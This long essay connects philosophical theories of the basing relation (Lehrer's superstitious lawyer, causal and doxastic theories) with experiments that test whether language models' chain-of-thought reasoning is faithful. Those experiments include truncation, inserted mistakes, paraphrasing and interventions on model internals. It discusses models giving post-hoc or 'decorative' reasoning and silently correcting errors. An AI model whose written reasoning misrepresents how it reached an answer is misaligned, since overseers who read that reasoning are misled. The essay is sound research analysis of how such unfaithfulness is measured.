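Lehrer thought that the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If it does, the lawyer's belief must be justified, so he must base it on a good reason. The proof is the only good reason he has, and it neither produced the belief nor sustains it. It would follow that a person can base a belief on a reason that isn't a cause of it, which causal theories deny.

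McCain takes the proof to be causally irrelevant to the lawyer's belief and denies that the lawyer has knowledge. It isn't clear that his definition supports this verdict, because the result depends on which influences an experimenter may remove. If the lawyer's desire is part of a fixed background, removing the cards removes the belief, and the proof fails condition 3. But McCain includes desires among the variables that an experimenter may set. If the experimenter switches off both the cards and the desire, the proof is enough to convince the lawyer, and removing it as well removes the belief. All three conditions then seem to hold, so the definition would count the proof as the lawyer's basis.

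### Theories that side with Lehrer

Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping a causal theory. He started from ordinary overdetermination, as in Sally's case. The proof is different from Sally's reason, because it isn't holding the lawyer's belief up at all. Swain called it a "pseudo-overdeterminant". A reason *c* pseudo-overdetermines a belief *e* if two things are true:

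- *c* isn't a cause of *e*; and
- if none of the actual causes of *e* had occurred, but *c* and *e* had occurred anyway, then *c* would have caused *e*.

On Swain's theory, someone bases a belief on any reason that causes it or pseudo-overdetermines it, either directly or through a chain of other reasons.

The clause "and *e* had occurred anyway" matters because, if the lawyer had never consulted the cards, his desire would have stopped the proof from convincing him. Swain instead considers the closest situation in which the cards play no part and the lawyer still believes that his client is innocent. His desire must be absent from that situation, since it would have prevented the belief. Without the desire, nothing prevents the proof from convincing him, so the proof causes the belief.

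Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's theory with a case about a pendulum. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length. But she also knows that she could calculate the length from the period. If her measurement hadn't caused her belief about the length, and she had held both beliefs anyway, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, which is backwards. Swain could answer that she would need to make a new inference in that situation, and that his theory should ignore situations in which people make new inferences.

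Turri's objection is harder to answer. In his example, which Schönherr retells, the Red Sox win a baseball game because Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly. Pedro Martinez, who would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't played, spends the game in the clubhouse and makes no difference to the victory. Similarly, a reason that would have produced a belief, but didn't, doesn't seem to explain why the person has it.

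Doxastic theories (from the Greek word for belief) instead hold, in their simplest form, that someone bases a belief in p on a reason *r* if she believes *r* and also believes that *r* is a good reason to believe p. The second belief is a meta-belief, a belief about her own reasons. The lawyer has it, because he recognises that the proof is sound. Tolliver's own doxastic theory adds a condition about how learning *r* would raise the person's confidence, which is meant to get the direction of basing right in the pendulum case. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) separately lists theories that appeal to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked.

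Doxastic theories may require too much thought from the person reasoning. Paul Boghossian describes two children, Luke and Drew, playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle against a tree, works out that Drew wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and looks behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of a premise. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, reply that a child who can ask and answer "why?" already has a rough idea of what a good reason is, which is all the theory requires.

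A more serious worry is that a person can approve of a reason without using it. Ram Neta imagines Roderick, a dying philosopher whose only achievement was a solution to a famous problem about the definition of knowledge. Roderick learns that his solution fails, and he believes that this failure supports the conclusion that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, and the despair makes him believe that his life was worthless. He believes the premise, the conclusion, and that the premise supports the conclusion, but he never inferred the conclusion from the premise. Bondy and Carter respond with a stronger condition, which requires a person to believe that her own belief in the premise is a good reason for her belief in the conclusion. They think Roderick doesn't believe this about his own beliefs.

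Even the stronger condition may be too easy to meet. In another case, Ezekiel slavishly believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to say that he now bases all his other beliefs on his belief in God. A doxastic theorist can answer that Ezekiel's new belief is too general, since it isn't about any of his other beliefs in particular. Mittag (2002), in *On the Causal-Doxastic Theory of the Basing Relation*, contrasts it with a more specific belief. If Ezekiel came to think that his belief in God was a good reason to believe that he had seen an armadillo, then a non-causal theorist should accept, other things being equal, that he bases the armadillo belief on his belief in God. But it is still hard to accept that he does if he thinks the reason is good only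 because his leader told him so.

Korcz's own theory, published in 2000, offers two ways to base a belief on a reason. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, either of these is enough:

- The reason causes or sustains the belief by a route that runs entirely through the person's beliefs, perceptions and inferences, and the person hasn't rejected it as a reason.
- The person has a meta-belief, or a direct awareness, that the reason is a good one for the belief. The reason and the belief must themselves help to cause this meta-belief, by the same kind of internal route, and the person must have no contrary meta-belief.

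The causal part excludes Sylvia, because dropping a cup of tea isn't a mental step. The lawyer qualifies through his meta-belief, but Ezekiel doesn't, because his meta-belief comes from his cult leader and not from the beliefs it is about. Critics complain that the theory joins two unrelated conditions to get the right verdicts. Its defender can answer that people take account of reasons in two ways, by responding to them and by reflecting on them. Reflection also involves a cause, because the reason must help cause the judgement that it is a good reason, even though it doesn't have to cause the belief.

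### Whether the lawyer could exist

Many causalists deny that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman wrote that, insofar as he clearly imagines the lawyer believing this solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows it or is justified in believing it. Korcz sets out Robert Audi's reasons for the same verdict. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client was guilty. He would have believed in his client's innocence even if it had been false, and he would have accepted any other falsehood the cards indicated. A belief justified by good evidence shouldn't be true by luck in this way.

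Korcz answers that all of these points concern the unreliability of the cards. Even if the cards were perfectly reliable and the lawyer knew it, he might still base his belief partly on the proof. But this version of the case is less useful to Lehrer. If the cards are good evidence, they alone justify the lawyer, and we can no longer infer from his being justified that he bases his belief on the proof.

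Bondy and Carter accept that the lawyer may lack knowledge, because the cards could easily have come out differently. They claim only that he bases his belief on the proof, since he infers his client's innocence from it and inference is enough for basing. To make the point without the tarot, they describe another lawyer, who works for a group of brain scientists. She has good evidence that her client is innocent and recognises, through careful reasoning, that it is good. But the scientists have made all evidence about the client's guilt or innocence causally inert for her. She would make the evidence effective if she could. Bondy and Carter ask causalists to explain why the evidence's lack of effect should matter for basing if she has drawn a normal inference.

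A causalist can reply that she hasn't drawn a normal inference, because in a normal inference believing the premises causes belief in the conclusion. But the dispute is about whether inferring is more than believing the premises, believing the conclusion and approving of the link between them. Mittag suggests that people who side with a lawyer like Lehrer's may be tacitly assuming that the good reasoning comes to sustain the lawyer's belief, as it usually would.

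Wallbridge, whom Bondy and Carter answer on a related point, argues that Lehrer's case is probably impossible. The example works only if the lawyer can accept the premises of a proof, see that they entail his client's innocence, and still believe that his client is guilty. But a state of mind that doesn't respond at all to what the person acknowledges as conclusive evidence may not be a belief, and someone who isn't moved by an entailment may not have seen it.

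Wallbridge also argues that even if the case is possible, it is ambiguous, and that the more realistic ways of imagining it don't threaten causal theories. The lawyer might be in denial, in which case the proof has already convinced him at some level that his client is innocent, and the cards only let him admit it. Or his emotions might keep him from appreciating the proof until the cards calm him down, and his appreciation of it then causes his belief. In both versions the proof is a cause of his belief. Wallbridge thinks people who credit the lawyer with knowledge are imagining one of these versions, while people who deny it are imagining a man whom the proof leaves completely unmoved.

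The claim of ambiguity is more convincing than the claim of impossibility, which depends on contested views about what a belief is. The ambiguity claim also explains why careful readers disagree sharply about the lawyer. It works less well for the case of the brain scientists, because the story explicitly includes their interference. For that case, a causalist has to rely on the claim that the lawyer can't fully appreciate evidence that has no effect on her.

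### What non-causalists lose if the case fails

Schönherr observes that philosophers built non-causal theories of basing almost entirely to accommodate the case of the superstitious lawyer. Without that case, causalists have the stronger position, because they also have a positive argument, which applies Davidson's challenge to belief. The reason for which someone believes something helps explain why she believes it, and it is hard to see how a reason could do that without being part of the belief's causal history.

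Neta's story about Toshiro supports the causalist side. Toshiro watches a CNN report that Russian forces have bombed civilian targets in Syria, and he believes that they have. But subliminal messages from his television gave him this belief a few milliseconds before he took in the report, and left him temporarily unable to draw conclusions from it. Although he thinks the report justifies his belief, the messages seem to explain the belief and the report doesn't. Bondy and Carter hold that a basis can explain a belief non-causally, but they don't say how.

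Still, non-causalism loses support only for its boldest claim, that someone can believe something for a reason that has no effect on the belief at all. Hieronymi's account of settling a question, for example, doesn't require that claim. And if Wallbridge is right that nobody can recognise a proof as conclusive and remain unmoved, then recognising it guarantees the causal connection. A doxastic theorist could then say that recognition is enough for basing after all, at least where the evidence is conclusive. Cases in which the two always occur together can't show whether basing consists in recognition or causation.

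Schönherr gives another case, with less strange psychology than the lawyer's. Judy is a juror who decides that the defendant is guilty as soon as she sees his strange moustache. She then follows the trial closely and hears evidence that decisively proves his guilt. She would be disposed to revise her belief if she lost some of that evidence, and to keep it because of the evidence if he shaved off the moustache. But for now, only the moustache sustains her belief. Schönherr compares the evidence to a thermostat that controls a room's temperature even though the weather has been mild and it has never switched on the heating. He concludes that evidence can justify Judy's belief without causing it.

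The case extends Ian Evans's theory that someone bases a belief on a reason if and only if she is disposed to revise the belief when she loses the reason. Evans speaks of a disposition because someone with ten sufficient reasons won't change her mind if she loses one. The other nine mask the disposition without removing it.

The Judy case supports non-causalism less than it might seem to, because Schönherr's conclusion is about justification. He grants that the argument from explanation is persuasive about basing. A causalist could therefore accept his verdict on Judy and give up the principle that a reason justifies a belief only if the person bases the belief on it. Lehrer's argument needs that principle, so it would then fail for another reason.

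Causalists haven't settled the matter either. Titus and Carter argue in *What the Tortoise Should Do* that existing theories fail in one of two ways. Some describe a neutral process that leaves out the person's own grasp of her reasons, while others add linking principles that demand too much thought and threaten an infinite regress. And even if no human being is like Lehrer's lawyer, as some object, something else might be.

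To find out whether someone holds a belief for a particular reason, a test would have to look for different things under different theories:

- Causal theories such as Moser's, Turri's and Ye's: whether the reason produces or sustains the belief, and whether it does so by the right kind of route.
- McCain's definition: whether the reason directly affects the belief once redundant causes are out of the way, and whether it is enough for the belief when all the others are gone.
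- Swain's theory: failing an actual causal link, whether the reason would cause the belief in the closest situation where the actual causes are missing but the belief remains.
- Evans's theory: whether the person is disposed to revise the belief on losing the reason, even if other reasons currently mask that disposition.
- Doxastic theories: whether the person takes the reason to be a good one for this belief, whatever happens to the belief when the reason is removed.
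- Korcz's theory: either an internal causal route from a reason that the person hasn't rejected, or a judgement that the reason is good, along with evidence of what caused that judgement.

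## Experiments that edit the written reasoning

Philosophers disagree about what a test of someone's reasons should look for. Researchers who edit a model's chain of thought mostly check whether the answer changes. The standard versions of their tests come from a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model that is now several generations old, so its scores are poor evidence about current models. The paper still matters because later researchers adopted its methods, and often its interpretation of an unchanged answer.

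### Truncation and the area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions from eight existing collections, which cover school science, algebra, logic, everyday knowledge and common misconceptions. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, and after each chain they asked for the single most likely answer. The chains averaged four sentences. In one question, from a set of algebra problems called AQuA, 30% of a fictional people called the Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and picked that option.

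In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain short at every sentence boundary, starting with no sentences, and had the model answer from what remained. They counted how often it gave the same answer as with the full chain.

They condensed the results into a score called the area over the curve. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a set of three-sentence chains gives these results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
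|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full chain | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

If these rates are plotted against the fraction of the chain kept and the points are joined with straight lines, the area under the line is the average height of its three segments, (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.78, and the area over it is about 0.22. This method is called the trapezoid rule. The paper doesn't state which rule it uses, and the choice matters for such short chains because holding each rate constant until the next cut would give 0.30 instead of 0.22. The researchers calculated a score for each chain length and averaged the scores, weighting each by the share of chains with that length. If 60% of the chains had three sentences and scored 0.22, and 40% had four and scored 0.32, the overall score would be 0.26.

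A score of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer, and a higher score means that the answer depended more on the text. Calling the reasoning "post-hoc" because of a low score assumes that if the model would give an answer from less text, it had already reached that answer by that point. This assumption can be false. Suppose a pupil can add 264 and 964 in her head but does the sum on paper. She would give the same answer if a teacher took the paper away, but that doesn't show she had the answer before she started writing, because she may have got it from the paper. Another pupil might have known the answer and written out the working only for show, and the test would give both pupils the same score.

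### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues had a second model write the mistakes. In the Huhulian example, it changed 24% to 20%. The original model continued from there, calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The test's verdict depends on the assumption that a model using its reasoning will carry the mistake through to a different answer. The Huhulian example nearly breaks this assumption. The paper says that when the model's mistaken result isn't an option, the model often picks the closest one, and cites this example. But the mistaken result was 6%, and the model picked 4.67% even though its original answer, 7.2%, was closer. Had it picked the closest option, it would have followed the mistake and still given its original answer, and the test would have counted it as ignoring its reasoning.

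The researchers judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so some of the others may not have been mistakes that mattered. The model also rewrites the rest of the chain after each inserted mistake, so random sampling alone can change the answer. A fair comparison would require measuring how often the answer changes when the model rewrites the same part of the chain with no mistake inserted.

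The scores varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
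| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Accuracy alone nearly determines the truncation result for ARC Easy. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without a chain of thought, it must be right both ways at least 92% of the time, so removing the whole chain can change the answer in at most about 8% of cases, whatever the model was doing when it wrote the chain. The higher scores for algebra (0.44 and 0.52) than for easy science (0.02 and 0.07) therefore need not mean that the model reasoned more honestly about algebra. More generally, truncation scores fall as accuracy without a chain rises, except on TruthfulQA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may depend more on its text when it can't do the task otherwise.

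They also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended more on its chain of thought than the 175-billion-parameter model's answers did. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, the chain mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning might do better to choose a less capable model. That is good advice for someone who wants a model that needs its written reasoning to answer well, but it is weaker as a claim about faithfulness, because a more capable model has more ways of reaching an answer, and this alone would lower its score.

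An answer can also depend on the written reasoning without being more accurate for it. On LogiQA, the chains often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it. A reason can lead a model to an answer without being a good reason, and the paper accepts that reasoning may be faithful even where it doesn't help.

### Rewording the chain

The paraphrase test instead looks for information hidden in the choice of words or punctuation. If such information produced the answer, the causal chain would be deviant, like the one in which the sight of Sylvia leads to a scalded leg.

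Lanham and colleagues had only the opening of each chain reworded because the model almost always states its answer near the end, and a reworded statement of the answer would obviously lead to the same answer. Accuracy hardly changed, which counts in the reasoning's favour. (In a further test they replaced the chain with strings of dots and found no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the extra computing time alone doesn't explain why written reasoning helps.)

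The paraphrase test assumes that rewording keeps everything a reader would recognise as the reason and removes everything else. The paper's own example shows how hard this is to guarantee. In the original chain, being waves is "the only similarity" between light and sound, while in the reworded version they are similar in being waves and differ in many fundamental ways. Someone choosing between several supposed similarities could reasonably find the first sentence more helpful. If the answer had changed, this loss of content might have explained the change without any hidden code.

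An unchanged answer in the paraphrase test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model whose answers did not depend on its chain of thought would pass perfectly. A pass is informative only where another test has shown that the text affects the answer, as on AQuA. Even then, it rules out only one way of being unfaithful, which is all the researchers intended each test to do.

### Tests without a correct answer to check against

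Lanham and colleagues accepted that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and claimed only that reasoning that isn't post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful. They had no ground truth (an independent record of the model's actual reasoning), so they couldn't say whether they had covered every possible explanation or how much weight each test deserved.

Some later papers draw stronger conclusions from these scores. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) takes a low truncation score to mean that most of the reasoning is post-hoc rationalization. It also takes a correct answer despite inserted errors as a sign that the model isn't faithfully following its reasoning.

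One substitute for ground truth is human judgement. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several measures with human labels for 633 chains from two open models. It scored each measure on how reliably the measure ranked chains labelled unfaithful above chains labelled faithful, where guessing would score 0.5. Checking only whether the final answer was wrong scored 0.696. A measure based on removing steps scored slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance, and among chains with wrong answers no measure did detectably better than guessing. These results remove one possible reason for trusting the measures, but they don't show that the measures fail to track the model's real process, because the people who label chains can't see that process either.

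Truncation tests also don't check when the text itself gives the answer. Suppose a model settles on an answer halfway through its chain, writes it down at that point, and spends the rest checking. A truncation test will count the second half as post-hoc, even though the text correctly shows when the model settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often a model had internally settled on its answer by the midpoint, and how well the timing of this internal commitment matched the arrival of the answer in the text. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two measures was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, so knowing that a model commits early is almost no help in predicting whether its text conceals this.

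### Corrected mistakes

Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime, and a researcher changes "91 = 7 × 13, so no" in its reasoning to "91 = 7 × 14" and lets it continue. The model writes "Wait, 7 × 14 is 98. 91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime", and answers "no". It has responded to the inserted line, but because its answer is the same as before, the mistake test counts this as the model ignoring its reasoning.

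This seems to be common in at least some models. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a manuscript submitted to a conference, studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might or might not need written steps for it. To make the steps comparable, they generated 256 chains in a fixed format based on what the model normally writes. For 111 + 435, the chain calculates 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546, and then states the sum twice.

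In their first experiment, they altered a number in one step and looked at what the model wrote immediately afterwards. If they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", for example, the output matching the edit would be 641. Averaged over five steps, the model produced the matching output 39.3% of the time. Even where it only had to copy a sum it had just written, it copied the altered number only about half the time.

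After the edit, they let the model continue freely, and two people labelled 60 of the continuations. The table shows what the model did, how the mistake test counts each outcome, and how a rule from another paper would probably count it.

| What the model did | Continuations | Final answer | Mistake test | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 44 (73.3%) | Original | Ignored its reasoning | Faithful |
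| Carried the error through | 2 (3.3%) | Altered | Used its reasoning | Faithful |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 6 (10.0%) | Original | Ignored its reasoning | Unfaithful |
| Worked with the error, then gave the original answer anyway | 8 (13.3%) | Original | Ignored its reasoning | Unfaithful |

By the rule from 2023, the model ignored its reasoning in 58 of 60 cases. Kang and colleagues argue that 46 of the 60 look like real reasoning, because a model can take a false step into account either by following it or by rejecting it. The sample is small and comes from only five addition problems. But when Kang and colleagues had another language model label all 3,072 continuations, it found explicit corrections in 66.6% of them.

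The last two rows are the suspicious ones. In one example of cancelling, the researchers changed the start of 252 + 175 to "252 + 500". The model continued with "− 325" and arrived at the correct sum of 427. It is hard to see how the model could have chosen 325 without getting 175, or the final sum, from somewhere other than the edited line.

The alternative rule comes from Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted misleading steps into the reasoning of six open models, such as a restatement of the question in which the label of each option had moved along by one. Another language model then judged whether the model had openly corrected the inserted step or followed it. Let $a$ be the original conclusion, $a'$ the conclusion after the insertion, and $\phi(a)$ the conclusion that the inserted step should lead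 to. The score is:

- 1 if the model openly corrected the step and $a' = a$;
- 1 if the model followed the step and $a' = \phi(a)$;
- 0 otherwise.

This is a clear improvement, because it checks whether the conclusion fits what the model wrote about the inserted step. Even so, the six models averaged only between 46% and 58% on a set of hard science questions. The scores also depended on the insertion's wording, so the test partly measures the effect of how the edit is made. Models usually scored higher when the inserted step was worded as a second look at the question than as a simple continuation.

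Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list "silent error correction" as a form of unfaithfulness, where a model makes a mistake in its text and corrects it internally without saying so. On this view, a correction that the model states in its text isn't unfaithful.

It can be difficult to tell open from silent corrections at scale. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used a language model as a judge to classify how the smaller Gemma-2-9B responded to 21,238 edits. The judge counted 45.3% of the responses as silent bypass, 26.9% as open correction and 27.8% as following the error. But with different wordings of the judge's instructions, silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89% of the continuations that didn't follow the error. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so people can apply the distinction consistently, but the automatic judge had overcounted corrections.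 On grade-school maths, Gemma openly corrected only 1.6% of the errors and silently bypassed nearly all the rest. Open correction therefore can't explain every unchanged answer, and its rate in GPT-OSS-20B may be unusual.

How a model handled an error also depended on how hard the task was. Gemma carried altered numbers through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. This makes sense if the model uses whatever it can to reach a correct answer and has fewer other ways to get there when the question is hard.

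A model that openly corrects an inserted error isn't necessarily reasoning faithfully either. Kang and colleagues point out that it may have already known the correct sum and noticed only that the inserted line wouldn't lead there. "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" would then be part of a justification for an answer it already had. A model's continuation can sometimes reveal rationalization but can't rule it out.

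### When the edit changes the mechanism

The corrections raise a more general worry that the model may normally use its written steps but stop because a researcher has tampered with them. Kang and colleagues investigated this at the step that adds the tens, such as 511 + 30 = 541, where editing the text produced the matching altered output only 21.1% of the time.

Each layer of a language model updates an internal representation of every word or number in the text and passes it on. The researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the number's internal representation, one layer at a time, with the representation from a run with a different number. Replacements in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 19, mostly produced the altered sum, while those in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum in place.

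They suggest that the early layers detect that something is wrong with an edited number, so that the model can avoid relying on it. A change in the middle layers comes after this check but before the model has determined a result. The failure of late changes doesn't need this explanation, since the information may already have moved elsewhere in the model. The contrast between the early and middle layers is more interesting, because the same change to the same number has a different effect depending only on when it is made.

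Their other experiment used attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text. They recorded attention patterns from 20 unedited additions and forced the model to use those patterns while it processed edited ones. If the model normally relies on the written number and looks away only when the number seems wrong, this should make it rely on the edited number too. They compared three conditions:

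- with attention left free to adjust, the model gave the altered sum 21.1% of the time;
- with attention frozen to patterns from unedited additions, it did so 73.3% of the time (the match with the share of corrections is a coincidence);
- with attention frozen to patterns from other edited additions, it did so 14.7% of the time.

The third condition, a control, shows that freezing attention doesn't in itself push the model towards the altered sum, and that the effect depends on whether the frozen pattern comes from an edited or an unedited run. So the low figure in the ordinary test seems to result partly from the edit.

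This is good evidence for one step of one task in one model, but the other results are less clear. Freezing attention at the step that adds the hundreds made the model write more or less random numbers. At one of the copying steps, both kinds of frozen pattern lowered the rate of altered outputs. The researchers also tried subtracting a direction in the model's internal states that they call "doubt", which earlier work had associated with backtracking. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, but edited states didn't contain more "doubt" on average than unedited ones, and they consider the result inconclusive. They suspect that another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, uses its written steps much more often when adding numbers.

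A simpler result from the same paper may be the most striking. In the example chain, the number 511 appears twice, once as the result of the first addition and once at the start of the second. The researchers edited each copy separately and then both together:

| Edited text | Model writes the altered sum |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100.0% |

When both copies were changed, the model always followed the text, even though the preceding line now contained a false equation such as 111 + 400 = 611. When the copies disagreed, it mostly used some other source, probably the two numbers in the original question. A researcher who edited only one copy would therefore conclude that the text rarely determines the sum, but that conclusion would rest on a conflict that never occurs in unedited chains, where the copies always agree.

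McCain borrows Woodward's interventionist account of causation, on which an intervention on a cause must affect the outcome only through that cause. An edit to a line of reasoning violates this condition if it also makes the model rely less on that line, which can cancel the effect of the changed content. The mistake test then accurately measures how the model responds to tampering with its reasoning, which is not what it was meant to test.

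Some researchers state this condition openly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* measures how often deleting a sentence changes the answer, and claims to prove that this is a sound estimate of causal effect. The proof assumes that the model treats the shortened chain as genuine reasoning, and the authors admit that the estimate is biased if it doesn't. They reply that shuffling the sentences gives similar results, which they take as evidence that the model isn't compensating for the deletions. This is weak evidence, because a model that can go back to the question will cope with shuffled sentences as well as missing ones.

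### How many routes to the answer?

The same paper makes an argument that would deal with overdetermination if it worked. It defines the necessity of a chain's steps as the share of sentences that change the answer when removed one at a time. Among the 16 models tested, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative".

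Someone might object that GPT-5.4 has several good routes to its verdict, so that removing one makes no difference. The authors reply by turning their point about $k$ independent routes, of which deleting one sentence disrupts at most $1/k$, into a bound on necessity:

$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k}, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}.$$

They say that with a necessity of 0.001, GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent routes to a simple verdict on a film review. They reject the objection because that would be absurd.

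But the inequality sets an upper limit on $k$, and the argument needs a lower one. If $k$ is at most 1,000, there could be only two routes, or one. The argument also confuses the share of routes that an edit disrupts with the share of edits that change the answer. Suppose a review calls a film slow and badly acted, and the model writes one sentence about each fault. Either sentence is enough for "negative". Deleting either one disrupts half of the routes but leaves the answer unchanged, so necessity is zero with only two routes. Ordinary redundancy would therefore produce what the researchers saw, and it is not an absurd explanation.

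One of the DeepSeek-R1 models had a necessity of 91% on grade-school maths, so most of its individual sentences had no substitute in the rest of the text. Low necessity is harder to interpret, because the model may not use its text at all, may have written the same point several times, or may be working from the question. On the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that mostly restated one another, saying for example that slowness is a flaw and that the tone is critical. Any one of the five was enough for the model to answer "negative". The review also stayed in the prompt when sentences were removed or isolated, so the model could have judged it afresh each time.

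Another experiment in the paper fits the redundancy explanation fairly well. The authors wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Claude Opus, a general-purpose Anthropic model whose reasoning they classify as decorative, had a necessity of 3% on reviews with a single signal and 35% on the conflicting ones. The figure for DeepSeek-V3.2, also a general-purpose model, rose from 8% to 28%. Removing a sentence from a chain mattered more when the sentences weren't all interchangeable. The low scores on the simpler reviews were therefore not a fixed feature of the models, though this doesn't show that the models had been using their written sentences on those reviews.

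Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate necessity from sufficiency in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using definitions adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A step's necessity is the probability that a correct answer would have been wrong had the step been corrupted. A chain's sufficiency is the probability that supplying it would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. A sufficient chain can contain unnecessary steps. When they removed such steps from chains on grade-school maths problems, the average chain shrank from about eight steps to two, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Their version of the test also requires the model's new continuation to differ in meaning from the deleted part, which stops the model from restoring the deleted idea.

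Papers that aim to shorten chains of thought can treat an unnecessary step as waste, but a researcher studying faithfulness can't, because that step may still have produced the answer. To apply McCain's definition of basing, the researcher would first disable the other routes to the answer and then remove the step. The paired edits to the number 511 come close to this. But some of the other routes depend on the question and on what the model has memorised, which editing the chain of thought can't remove.

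### Where causalism comes in

None of these difficulties requires giving up causalism, the first of the three claims behind the tests. The second claim, that removing a cause changes the effect, leads the test to misjudge the pupil who could have done the sum in her head and the model with two good grounds for disliking a film. The third claim, that the particular edit would reveal the change, fails when the model restores a deleted line, corrects a false one, shifts its attention away from an edited number or works out the answer again from the question. Kang and colleagues found the problem with the simple edits by doing more careful causal experiments, as a causalist would recommend.

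A changed answer can also mislead, and here the tests assume more than causalism does. The string of dots lowered accuracy on some tasks, which Lanham and colleagues attributed to the model's inexperience with such text. Truncated or altered reasoning could confuse a model in the same way. The edit would then change the answer, but not because it removed a reason.

Kang and colleagues build causalism into their terms. They define a description as causal if it determines the output, and as a justification otherwise. They add that reasoning in which every step is causal must be faithful, while a justification may or may not be. The first claim is too strong, because a step could determine the answer through a deviant causal chain without being the model's reason for it. Non-causalists hold that a step could be the model's reason without determining its answer, but the definition of justification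 rules this out by stipulation.

Kang and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked to show her work for 4 + 7, remembers that the answer is 11, and only then writes down some steps. They call the steps a rationalization, because the steps justify the answer but didn't produce it. A doxastic theorist could reply that if she recognises the steps as a good reason to believe that the answer is 11, she now believes it for that reason as well, just as Lehrer's lawyer believes in his client's innocence because of the proof. Both sides expect her to keep saying "11" if someone erases the steps, so erasing them can't show which side is right.

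## Experiments on people influenced without noticing

Someone who writes out steps for 4 + 7 after remembering the answer knows that she remembered it. But psychologists have also run experiments in which they influence a person's choice without the person noticing and then ask for the person's reasons. The biasing-feature test does much the same to a language model. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what it proves when a person doesn't mention the influence.

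### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Interviewers running a supposed consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have had an effect. Some tests on language models also use position as a cue.

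The researchers found this effect by accident, while trying without success to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggested that shoppers may hold off on the first items they see and favour later ones.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. People also reported influences that weren't there. Some read an extract from a novel with a description of a messy crib, and 86% of them said the description had increased the emotional impact. But people who read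 the extract without the description reported the same impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct introspective access to the processes that lead to their judgements. On this view, people explain their judgements using implicit theories about what plausibly causes what. They would explain a preference for one pair of stockings by its sheerness rather than its position on a table, because sheerness is a more plausible reason for liking stockings.

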